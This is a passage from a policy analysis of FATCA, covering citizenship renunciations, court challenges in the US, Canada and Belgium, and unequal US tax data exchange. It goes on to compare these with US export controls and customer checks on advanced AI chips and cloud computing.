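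The record 6,705 names in 2020 probably also reflect a backlog. Boundless' *The Rise in U.S. Citizenship Renunciations* attributes the record to the pandemic and tax compliance burdens. But a name usually appears about six months after the person gives up citizenship, and more than 5,300 of the 2020 names were in the lists for the first half of the year, so most of those people must have renounced before the pandemic closed offices. The lists for the second half of 2019 were unusually short, with 444 names in total. The average for 2019 and 2020 is about 4,400 a year, close to the figures for 2015 and 2024.

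The length of the list also depends on how many appointments consulates offer. IMI Daily's *American Millionaire Exodus Reaches Third Highest Level Ever in 2024* quotes tax adviser David Lesperance as saying that the State Department strictly limits how many people can renounce at each post. The list can then grow or shrink even if the number of people who want to renounce stays the same.

The same article says the IRS tracks only wealthy people and those with large tax bills, and it counts everyone listed from 2020 to 2024 as having a high net worth, but the list seems to include most people who renounce, rich or not. Applications to renounce rose from 956 in 2010 to 3,436 in 2014, according to Fox News' *State Department cuts fee to renounce US citizenship by 80% to $450*, and the IRS listed 3,415 names in 2014. The State Department estimated 4,661 applications for fiscal year 2024, also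 close to the IRS total.

FATCA alone can't have started the increase. The list for the last quarter of 2009 already had 503 names, more than double the total for all of 2008, and FATCA did not become law until March 2010. By then, the UBS case had made foreign accounts much riskier for anyone who hadn't reported them. FATCA is a better explanation for the second and larger rise, from 2013 to 2016, when banks were preparing their systems and starting to question customers.

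US tax records also suggest that paperwork mattered more than tax to people who renounced US citizenship. The typical person who renounced had long lived abroad, was only slightly wealthier than the typical American, and had reported little or no US tax due. Such a person saves almost no tax by renouncing, but no longer has to file US returns and can truthfully tell a bank that they are not American.

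FATCA therefore probably did increase renunciations, though nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the older filing rules or the fear that followed the UBS case. Some people also leave for reasons unrelated to banks. *Why thousands of Americans are giving up their citizenship* (Ward, 2026) describes Erin Klatt, who moved to New Zealand for a mixture of personal and political reasons. Even 5,000 renunciations a year is about one for every thousand Americans abroad, so most of those who find FATCA a nuisance evidently put up with it.

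### What relief people have received

The State Department cut the fee for renouncing US citizenship from $2,350 to $450 on April 13, 2026, partly because of the difficulties people had reported with FATCA. It had charged nothing until 2010, when it introduced a $450 fee, and it raised the fee to $2,350 in 2014 to cover its costs as requests increased. Of the people who commented on the proposed cut, 543 thought $450 was still too high, and many compared it with the $130 cost of renewing a passport. The department refused to refund people who had already paid the higher fee. The Association of Accidental Americans had challenged that fee in court and lost in 2023, and its appeal was still pending in March 2026.

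In 2019, the IRS created a separate procedure for people who never knew they had US tax duties. Former citizens with less than $2 million and a small unpaid tax bill can settle their tax affairs without paying the tax or having a Social Security number. They still have to renounce their citizenship before filing six years of returns.

In 2024 the IRS also extended a temporary concession for banks in Model 1 countries that can't obtain a US taxpayer number for an old account. It covers reports for 2025 to 2027, as long as the bank asks the customer for the number every year, searches its electronic records for it and reports the customer's date of birth. This gives banks less reason to close such accounts, but it doesn't change what the customer owes or has to file.

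Taxing Americans abroad only on their US income would go much further. Representative LaHood's bill to allow this expired on January 3, 2025, about two weeks after he introduced it, according to IMI Daily's *Bill to End Overseas American Taxation Expires*. Democrats Abroad's *Where Are We on Residence-Based Taxation?* (2025) reports that more than 4,300 overseas Americans answered the group's survey about the bill and overwhelmingly supported it, though people who respond to a campaign are likely to be supporters. A new version would need an official estimate of how much revenue the government would lose. The bill still had no such estimate in mid-2026, and Greenback Expat Tax Services did not expect any change to take effect before 2027.

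### Constitutional challenges in the United States and Canada

American courts never decided whether FATCA is constitutional. In *Crawford v. US Treasury*, Senator Rand Paul and several Americans with ties abroad argued that the law and the intergovernmental agreements violated the Constitution. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have "standing", which means a real injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

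A customer whose bank has closed their account may have suffered a real loss without being able to bring a constitutional claim against anyone. FATCA didn't order the closure, so an American court may treat it as the foreign bank's own choice, and the US Constitution doesn't bind that bank.

In the Canadian challenge, the court did rule on the law itself. Canada's FATCA agreement took effect in June 2014. Two women born in the United States but raised in Canada asked the Federal Court to strike down the Canadian legislation that implemented it. They argued that giving their bank records to the IRS was an unreasonable search or seizure, and that the law discriminated against them based on their national origin.

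In 2019 the court rejected both arguments. It accepted that collecting the records was a seizure but found it reasonable, partly because people expect less privacy for basic bank data used for tax purposes. It also found that treating the women differently from other Canadians was not discrimination under the constitution. In the court's view, Canada had good reason to protect its banks from the 30% tax, and the duties the women complained about came from a citizenship that American law gave them. The women also lost their appeal.

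### The Belgian data protection case

JC's case has been more successful so far. European data protection law, now mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires authorities to collect only the data they need for a specific purpose. In May 2023 the Belgian Data Protection Authority found that sending accidental Americans' data to the IRS was unlawful and banned the transfers. A Brussels appeals court annulled the decision that December because the regulator had not explained its reasoning adequately.

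The authority reached much the same view in April 2025, finding that the transfers broke the rules on proportionality, transparency and sending data outside Europe, as Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* explains. The finance ministry had not properly informed the people concerned and had never assessed the risks to their privacy. The decision gave the ministry a year to bring the transfers into line with the law, as PPC Land explains, although Fabien Lehagre, who leads the Association of Accidental Americans, told reporters that it prohibited them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium ordered to stop 'illegal' sharing of 'Accidental Americans' tax data*.

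Belgium appealed again. Data protection authorities elsewhere in the EU had reached different conclusions about FATCA, and the Belgian authority could not itself ask the EU Court of Justice to settle the matter, according to Mishcon de Reya's *24 Apr 2025 decision from Belgian Data Protection Authority*. The Brussels court could, and it referred 13 questions in November 2025, in the latest ruling in the case. The Belgian Data Protection Authority welcomed the referral, and Lehagre's association called it a "historic moment", according to The Brussels Times' *Top EU court to decide if Belgium can share 'Accidental Americans' tax*. PPC Land expects an answer in 2027 or 2028.

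Much depends on Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps international agreements signed before May 24, 2016 in force if they complied with the EU law of the time. Belgium says this protects its 2014 agreement, but the Belgian data protection authority says the agreement never complied with the older law. *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the Brussels court's doubts about the agreement: it covers all US nationals without first selecting accounts that pose a risk of tax avoidance, sets no time limit for keeping the data, and lets banks decide whether to apply the $50,000 exemption. The court also asked whether it matters that the United States doesn't guarantee to send equivalent data back, and whether Belgium must try to renegotiate.

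Belgium can cite two earlier rulings in its favor. Its Constitutional Court upheld the bank reporting law in 2017, and France's highest administrative court upheld the French agreement in 2019. But in 2022 the EU court ruled in a Latvian case that tax authorities may not collect personal data in a general and undifferentiated way. The Brussels court noted that the French judges could not have taken that ruling into account, and called their reasoning on proportionality "succinct".

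Prior selection is the hardest issue for FATCA's defenders. Under exchange on request, authorities selected people in advance, which is why it missed hidden accounts. If the EU court requires prior selection, automatic exchange will lose its main advantage. The ruling would also be hard to limit to FATCA, because the Common Reporting Standard also covers honest account holders. The court could instead require a limit on how long the IRS keeps the data, better notice to customers or a compulsory $50,000 exemption. Those changes would help people like JC and leave most of the system working.

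If JC wins outright, Belgium would have to stop sending the data, and Washington could then treat the agreement as broken and let the 30% tax apply. Belgian banks could again have to choose between US tax rules and European privacy law, as in 2011.

### Whether governments consented

Defenders reply that FATCA doesn't override foreign law, because foreign governments agreed to it and their parliaments changed the law themselves. This is formally true, and some governments do want the arrangement. Belgium has appealed twice to keep sending data. Article 49 of the GDPR allows some data transfers outside the EU in exceptional cases, and in April 2026 Spain circulated an informal paper proposing to amend it so that tax authorities could share data more easily, according to Colliander (2026), in *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR*. Other member states support the idea.

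Lehagre's side is resisting that change. The leader of an accidental Americans' group asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy authorities, to confirm that its limits on large, systematic transfers will still apply to tax data under the draft legislation (Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*). So in 2026 the argument in Europe is partly between governments and some of their own residents.

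Yet governments first agreed to FATCA under a threat to their banks, and any that would have preferred no agreement had little practical choice. "Consent under pressure" describes this more accurately than either side does. Large countries often get treaties this way, and the pressure doesn't make the resulting national laws invalid. The strongest legal objection is the narrower one that Belgium's parliament can change Belgian law but can't waive EU law. The EU court now has to decide whether it tried to do so in this case.

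### How much of the hardship comes from FATCA

Some banks have closed customers' accounts to avoid their duties under FATCA, so defenders give those customers a weak answer when they add that most of the duties fall on banks. The law also requires many taxpayers to file Form 8938 themselves.

The exemption for small accounts helps only a little. Banks can choose to ignore it, and a household saving for retirement or a house can easily pass the $50,000 limit. The exemption also doesn't help people whom a bank turns away because they were born in the US, since they never get an account.

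The evidence much more strongly supports the reply that the underlying problem is taxation by citizenship. Nearly all the comments sent to the State Department complained about it, and many supporters of the lower renunciation fee called such taxation the "real problem". Some of the rules they named, such as the harsh US tax treatment of foreign investment funds, are separate from FATCA. If the United States taxed only its residents, JC would have owed it no tax on his Belgian income, and his bank would have had little reason to care where he was born.

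FATCA still made that older rule matter to people who had lived for decades without noticing it. Until FATCA passed in 2010, the IRS had almost no way of finding out that an accidental American in Belgium existed, and his bank had no reason to ask whether he was American.

Changing the tax rule might not help JC quickly, either. LaHood's bill would have automatically given non-resident status to citizens born outside the United States, while others would have had to show that they had complied with US tax law for the previous five years. JC was born in the United States, so he would probably have had to start filing US tax returns before he could qualify.

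## The case that the United States demands information it does not give

When Belgium reports an accidental American's account to the IRS, it includes the balance. If a Belgian keeps savings in a Miami bank, the IRS may tell Belgium how much interest the account earned, but not its balance. If a company owns the Miami account, Belgium normally learns nothing. Critics conclude that FATCA depends more on American market power than on cooperation.

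The political scientist Lukas Hakelberg makes this case at length in *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020). Ordinary bargaining with tax havens should fail, because each haven that gives up secrecy loses customers to those that keep it, and the last haven would earn too much for anyone to pay it to stop. Hakelberg argues that FATCA overcame this problem because havens need the American market even more than they need secrecy. In 2013, Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, gave a similar explanation for his country's retreat from secrecy, saying that the Americans "do not leave us a choice".

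Hakelberg thinks the same power lets the United States keep secrecy of its own. The Obama administration wanted to catch Americans who hid money abroad, and those people could hardly defend their lawbreaking in public. American banks were free to lobby and would have fought any duty to report their foreign customers in the same detail, so the administration put nearly all the new work on foreign banks.

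### Watching a network and shutting others out

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, offer a more general theory of this kind of power. They argue that money and information move through networks with a few heavily connected hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone else. Many scholars had instead expected economic ties to make coercion less useful, since each side would depend on the other.

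Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a network's hub. It can collect information from the hub that its rivals can't get (the "panopticon effect"), or cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies can do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments, as long as they all agree. On the internet, the United States can make American companies hand over data, but it has no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

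FATCA combines the two effects. The records of a savings account in Ghent don't pass through New York, so the United States can't obtain them by watching payments there. Instead, it threatens to make access to the American market more expensive, and foreign banks send the records to avoid the cost. The threat is milder than a true chokepoint, since a bank that refuses can still make dollar payments.

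The two theories differ on whether Europe could do the same. Hakelberg emphasizes market size and a government's ability to regulate its market, which suggests that a united EU could bargain on similar terms. Farrell and Newman treat a state's position in the network as separate from the size of its market. On that view, the EU might still be the weaker side, because European banks need dollars more than American banks need euros.

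### What each side reports

The US Treasury offers its most favorable terms in its standard reciprocal agreement, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014). Even in that agreement, the two governments promise different things.

| Information | Partner sends to the IRS | IRS sends to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder's name, address and taxpayer number | Yes | Yes |
| Account number and name of the institution | Yes | Yes |
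| Account balance or value | Yes | No |
| Interest on bank deposits | Yes | Only for individuals, and only if the account earns more than $10 a year |
| Dividends | From any country | From US sources |
| Other investment income | From any country | From US sources, if US law already requires a report |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | No |
| People behind companies and trusts | Americans who control a foreign entity | No |

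Suppose an architect in Madrid has $1 million in a Miami bank at 4% interest. The IRS can send Spain her name and the $40,000 she earned, from which a Spanish inspector could guess the balance. Spain receives no report if she moves the money to an account that pays no interest, puts the account in the name of a Panamanian company, or has an American broker invest the money only in French shares. If an American used any of these arrangements in Madrid, Spain would normally report the American's name and balance to the IRS.

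The penalties are unequal too. A Spanish bank that keeps breaking the rules can eventually face the 30% tax. If an American bank breaks them, Spain can complain to Washington, but the agreement provides no equivalent tax on the American bank.

### Why Treasury needs Congress

The IRS can only pass on what American institutions report to it. US law makes them report various kinds of income paid to foreigners, but it doesn't generally make them report foreigners' account balances or who owns or controls their companies. FATCA doesn't fill this gap because it regulates foreign institutions. If Treasury signs an agreement with Spain, it still needs authority from Congress to make a Texas bank report more information.

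In the reciprocal agreements, the United States "acknowledges the need" for equal exchange and promises to pursue it through new regulations and by "advocating and supporting relevant legislation". This commits it only to try, and the partner country has no remedy if Congress does nothing.

Until 2012, American banks had to report interest paid to foreign residents only if they lived in Canada. Treasury then used the power it had and issued a regulation extending this requirement to individuals from every other country. The American Bankers Association warned that banks could lose billions of dollars in deposits. Bankers in Florida and Texas, whose banks hold a lot of Latin American money, sued the IRS, saying honest customers would leave for fear that the data would reach "rogue governments". The case failed in 2014, but since reporting interest alone led to a lawsuit, a rule on balances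 and company owners would have met much stronger resistance.

In its 2013 and 2014 budget proposals, the Obama administration asked Congress for the power to reciprocate fully. Hakelberg doubts that it tried very hard, because an early fight with American banks could have endangered FATCA. A former senior Treasury official told him, "If we try to make this perfect today, it will probably never happen." The Biden administration later made similar proposals, and Congress didn't pass those either.

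### Outside the Common Reporting Standard

The official American reason for staying out of the CRS is that FATCA is technically similar, according to the Tax Justice Network (2016). The two systems are similar for a bank in Zurich but very different for a bank in Miami, which under the CRS would have to report account balances and identify the people behind passive companies for customers from every partner country.

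The United States would gain little by joining the Common Reporting Standard. It already receives data on its taxpayers through FATCA, and it would still need FATCA for citizens living abroad. Joining would impose costs on American banks mainly for the benefit of foreign tax authorities, so Congress would have little reason to agree even if it had no wish to attract hidden money.

American trusts also attract people who want secrecy. Under FATCA, a foreign bank that holds money for a trust has to identify the people who set it up, control it and benefit from it. In 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, made American banks identify the owners of companies that open accounts. But if a trust owns the company, the bank can name the trustee, who may be a professional manager in South Dakota, and leave out the family that receives the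 money.

FinCEN's rule took effect in May 2018. Even where a bank records the real owner, the record stays in its files unless a foreign tax authority knows enough to ask for it.

### How much money moved to the United States

The most direct evidence comes from Casi and colleagues, whose study of deposits in havens also covered the United States. After the CRS took effect in most countries, deposits in the United States held by residents of EU and OECD countries were 10.9% higher than if they had followed the trend in other non-haven countries. They estimated the increase at about $60 billion in a working paper and $55 billion in the published version, where they also found that deposits in tax havens fell by about $45 billion.

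The timing is consistent with people moving money to avoid the CRS, but rising US interest rates could also explain it. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in December 2015, just before the first CRS countries started collecting data, while rates in the euro area stayed around zero. This made dollar deposits more attractive to honest savers too. The researchers controlled for changes in the countries where depositors lived, but their method can't easily separate the effect of the CRS from the effects of other changes that happened only in the United States.

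The data also combine individuals with companies, and they don't show whether anyone failed to declare the money. If both estimates are right, the United States gained about $10 billion more than the havens lost, so some of the new deposits probably came from elsewhere.

The earlier paper *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* (Hakelberg and Schaub, 2018) reached a similar conclusion for 2010 to 2015. It found that foreigners withdrew deposits from traditional havens, while foreign deposits in the United States grew faster than average. Austrian tax advisers told Hakelberg that some of their foreign clients had moved money to American banks after Austria accepted automatic exchange. This makes it more likely that secrecy explains part of the trend, though it doesn't show how much.

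Even if all $55 billion was hidden money, it would be less than half of 1% of the wealth that countries reported to each other under the CRS in 2024. But most of the money hidden in the United States is probably not in deposits. A rich family that wants secrecy is more likely to hold shares and bonds through a trust, and deposit statistics don't cover those. Trust registrations have multiplied in Nevada and South Dakota, but the studies don't show how much of the money in these trusts comes from foreigners who owe tax at home. Foreigners can clearly use the United States as a haven, but the amount of evasion it attracts could be small or very large.

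### The American defense

The United States does supply some data, including what matters for many savers. A German with an interest-bearing account in New York in her own name can expect the IRS to tell Germany about it. Treasury also has a reason to be selective about which governments receive data. It reserved the reciprocal agreement for countries that it believed would protect the data, according to FM magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion*. A Venezuelan businessman, for example, may have better reasons than avoiding tax to keep his government from learning what he owns. This concern justifies refusing some governments, but it doesn't explain why the United States doesn't send Germany account balances.

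American transparency rules outside FATCA are a weaker defense. A 2021 law required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, but in March 2025 Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The exemption benefits foreigners who want an anonymous American company, among others.

The United States is more likely to share information on crypto-assets. In July 2025 a White House working group recommended that Treasury consider rules for joining the OECD's crypto reporting framework (EY), and Treasury submitted draft rules that November, according to Forbes' *Offshore Crypto* (2025). If the United States joins, the IRS will send other countries data on their residents' accounts with American crypto platforms and receive data on Americans' accounts abroad (The Tax Adviser). The OECD was still waiting for the American rules in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury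 Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026)).

The United States may be more willing to reciprocate on crypto accounts than on bank accounts because it has more to gain. FATCA already gives it information on Americans' foreign bank accounts, but it still lacks data on many of their accounts on foreign crypto platforms.

There is also a good argument that one country had to act first. Hakelberg, despite his criticism, credits FATCA with making the CRS possible. Banks in secrecy countries had lobbied for the weakest form of cooperation they could get. Once FATCA forced them to build reporting systems, they preferred one worldwide standard to several different ones. If Congress had insisted on full reciprocity in 2010, American banks might have stopped the law, and the CRS might have come much later.

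That argument was strong in 2010 but is much weaker now, because the standard is established and the United States no longer has to stay outside it to get others to join. By Hakelberg's own logic about the last haven, the benefits of staying outside have grown as others have joined.

### Whether anyone can make the United States reciprocate

European politicians have proposed using FATCA's method against the United States. In 2016 a group in the European Parliament called for a "reverse FATCA", a levy on payments from the EU that pass through American banks, if Washington kept refusing to reciprocate fully (Tax Justice Network, *Apply withholding taxes to tackle tax haven USA*, 2016). The EU also reportedly considered putting the United States on its tax blacklist if it didn't agree to adopt the CRS by June 2019, so that member states could tax payments to American institutions (*Should the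 United States Adopt CRS?*, Michigan Law Review). The deadline passed, and the United States neither joined the CRS nor was put on the list.

Such threats are hard to believe because EU tax sanctions need the consent of every member state, so one government that fears for its own banks or its trade with America can block them. A levy would also hurt Europeans who borrow from American banks or invest through them. Senior German officials told Hakelberg that they had accepted partial data as better than nothing, and one explained that "the Americans don't need the German capital market to prosper."

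Hakelberg proposes giving the European Commission authority over international tax matters, so that the EU could threaten to restrict access to its whole market. But the member states would have to agree unanimously to give up their vetoes, and those that profit from foreign money have the least reason to agree. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* proposes that the United States join the CRS and that the standard add a withholding penalty like FATCA's. The penalty would deal with the standard's weak enforcement, but the proposal still depends on Congress acting against the wishes of American banks.

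A former Treasury official told Hakelberg that neither party is eager to anger banks in Miami "for no reason", and that real reciprocity will come only when politicians can weigh the banks' anger against some other consequence. No foreign government has yet created one. China may have done best, since its banks have had FATCA's protection for twelve years without a signed agreement, but there is no sign that it used threats to get this.

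Governments won a concession in 2012, when the United States relaxed its demands because they conflicted with European law. That could happen again if the EU Court of Justice rules that Belgium's transfers are unlawful because the United States doesn't guarantee equivalent data in return. European governments would then have to ask for better terms, and they could truthfully say that they had no legal power to accept less.

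## What US law already requires of foreign users of chips and cloud services

Since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States that uses advanced American chips has had to find out whether it supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. If it does, it needs a US license. No US law requires foreign data centers to report on their customers every year, as FATCA requires of foreign banks.

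How much a supplier has to find out depends mostly on where the chips are. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train an AI model on 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It could rent them from an American cloud company, a foreign reseller of an American company's service, or a foreign data center that owns its chips.

| Supplier | US law that applies in December 2026 | What the supplier must find out |
|---|---|---|
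| US cloud company with chips in the United States | Sanctions, and bans on helping certain weapons and military intelligence work; identity checks are only a proposal | Whether the customer, or an owner with at least half of it, is under sanctions |
| Foreign reseller of a US company's cloud service | The same rules bind the US company; if the chips are abroad, the November 2026 rule applies too | For chips abroad, which companies are behind large customers |
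| Foreign data center that owns US-designed chips | Export licenses and the November 2026 rule | Whether large customers or their parent companies are based in China, Macau or another embargoed country |

The Hangzhou company may face less scrutiny if it rents chips in Virginia than in Malaysia, because the newest rule covers chips abroad and the plan to check the customers of American cloud companies seems to have stalled.

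### How export rules follow a chip

An export license is permission to send a controlled product to a particular user or country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need one. The applicant, usually the seller, tells BIS who will receive the product and what they will do with it. BIS controls shipments out of the United States, later shipments between foreign countries, and changes of user or use within a foreign country ("in-country transfers").

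The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later (BIS, 2023). A supplier needs a license to send the chips to China. It also needs one to send them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS covers such chips through the foreign direct product rule. It subjects a foreign-made product to US export controls if the product results directly from certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment does. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so the rule can apply when a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server to a Malaysian company, even though neither company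 is American and the server never enters the United States.

The version for AI chips applies to shipments to any country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS can require a license for any of these shipments, though not all of them need one, and it can add a country to its list without having to show that the chip passed through America.

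### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

In January 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through a cloud service, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export required someone to receive a product, software or technology. If the Hangzhou company rents chips in Malaysia, it sends in data and gets back a trained model, but the chips stay in Malaysia and the operator can cut off the company's access the next day.

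This distinction makes sense if the danger is that a foreign army will keep or copy a machine, but much less sense for AI training, where the customer mainly wants the result of the calculation.

The statute had the same gap. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but does not explicitly mention remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). BIS could have declared that renting out chips counted as exporting them, but that would have contradicted its own advice and invited a dispute over its powers. Instead, in November 2026 it began requiring a supplier to get a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will rent them out in large numbers to companies from embargoed countries. Wiley's lawyers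 think this narrows the old position considerably but does not overturn it.

### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

The plan for American cloud companies began because foreign hackers were renting servers in the United States to attack American targets, and investigators often couldn't identify them. On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. Commerce asked for public comment that September but did not publish a proposal until January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024).

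The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. Each US provider would need a customer identification program, much like a bank's. The provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment method, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to verify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who really own or control it (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024).

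Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would tell Commerce how its program worked but would not routinely send the government its customers' names. But it would have to report a foreign customer who used its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. That duty came from a second executive order, which President Biden signed in 2023.

The proposal would also have reached some foreign companies. US providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). For example, a Jakarta firm that buys computing power from an American provider and sells it to Indonesian businesses would have to identify those businesses, or the provider would risk a penalty for continuing to supply it. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to watch the reseller, and Commerce would not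 need an inspector in Jakarta. Commerce could also forbid providers to deal with a particular foreign person or jurisdiction.

Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024). The 2021 order relies on an emergency powers law that punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, but no final rule appears to have followed. Companies would have had a year after the rule became final to build their programs, according to Mondaq (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on Trump's own order, so their delay probably isn't due to a lack of legal authority.

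The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, also suggests that the duties never took effect. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies the "legal clarity" they needed to do so. The bill would have much less purpose if providers already had to identify foreign customers and report on their AI training.

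Even if finalized, the 2024 proposal would not cover a Malaysian company that buys its own chips and rents them out under its own name, because the company is neither a US provider nor a reseller of a US provider's services. The United States can regulate such a company only through the chips it buys.

### Customer checks attached to chip sales

Since 2024 BIS has tried several ways of making chip buyers and sellers vouch for the people who will use the chips.

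| Measure | Check on the buyer or user | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center authorization, 2024 | BIS approves the operator in advance | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Some buyers promise not to pass on chips, or cloud access to them, outside a group of allied countries | Never enforced; formally rescinded November 2026 |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Chip factories check who designed an advanced chip | In force; tightened November 2026 |
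| Guidance on diversion, May 2025 | Sellers look for warning signs about the buyer | Current guidance |
| Terms for sales to China, January 2026 | BIS considers each application separately | In force |
| Licenses for Gulf companies, November 2025 | Security and reporting conditions, with details unpublished | Granted |

The data center authorization rewards operators for submitting to checks. In a country where chips need a license, an operator normally has to wait for approval of each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* lets suppliers ship to "preapproved trusted end users" without a separate license every time. Much of its framework comes from an older program in which approved companies accept visits by US officials. For customer identification, this has an advantage over ordinary licensing because officials can review how an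 operator chooses and monitors its customers before any chips arrive. But an operator that expects to fail the review doesn't have to apply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for allies, small buyers and approved data centers. The Biden administration published it on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office.

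Under one exception, buyers in some transactions had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a list of allied countries, and the promise also covered renting out access to the chips, according to JD Supra. For very large purchases, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. This requirement was probably the closest the United States has come to making promises about cloud customers a standard part of buying chips abroad.

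BIS defined a large purchase by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The limit for early certification was 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s. A separate exception let a supplier send one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

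The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of it. The administration considered the rule too complex and said it stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations (CM Trade Law, 2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

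On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, one of which listed warning signs for chip sellers, such as a buyer that can't confirm its data center has the power and cooling to run the chips it ordered. Guidance doesn't create a new license requirement, but CM Trade Law warns that BIS could treat a company more harshly for ignoring it. Checking power and cooling helps a seller detect a fake data center but provides little information about who will rent the chips in a real one.

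The foundry rule applies further up the supply chain. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), generally requires a factory to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption if the designer comes from a country that needs a license for such chips.

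In January 2026 the administration eased the rules for China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing license applications for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chinese buyers have to show adequate security procedures. Exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the sale won't delay US orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026).

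For most of 2026, a supplier needed a license to sell the Hangzhou company an H200, but the company could rent much faster chips in Malaysia without anyone applying for a license.

The Gulf licenses may contain the strictest customer checks, but outsiders can't tell because BIS keeps individual licenses confidential. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Those requirements presumably cover the companies' customers, since both companies planned to sell computing power to others.

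### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the first US rule to make the rental of chips abroad depend directly on who the customer is. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires. The Treasury Department, which also wrote the FATCA regulations, drafted the rule with the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

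A company that ships advanced chips to a data center needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips with about the same processing speed as the H200. Those chips would amount to more than two and a half times the threshold.

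The data center's operator has duties too. If it bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent 2,000 of them to the Hangzhou company, it needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand. BIS can regulate the rental under export law because it treats the new use as an in-country transfer of the chips. The rule doesn't ban such rentals, since BIS considers license applications case by case.

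To comply, data centers and chip sellers must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. Suppose a startup in Singapore asks for 1,000 chips. The operator must look beyond the Singapore address, because a Chinese group may own the startup through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The rule also covers indirect access, so going through a reseller doesn't avoid it.

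The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Malaysian company doesn't need a license merely because it employs a Chinese citizen, whereas FATCA applies to people because of their citizenship. The operator doesn't have to send the US government a regular list of customers. BIS learns about a customer if the operator applies for a license or if investigators ask.

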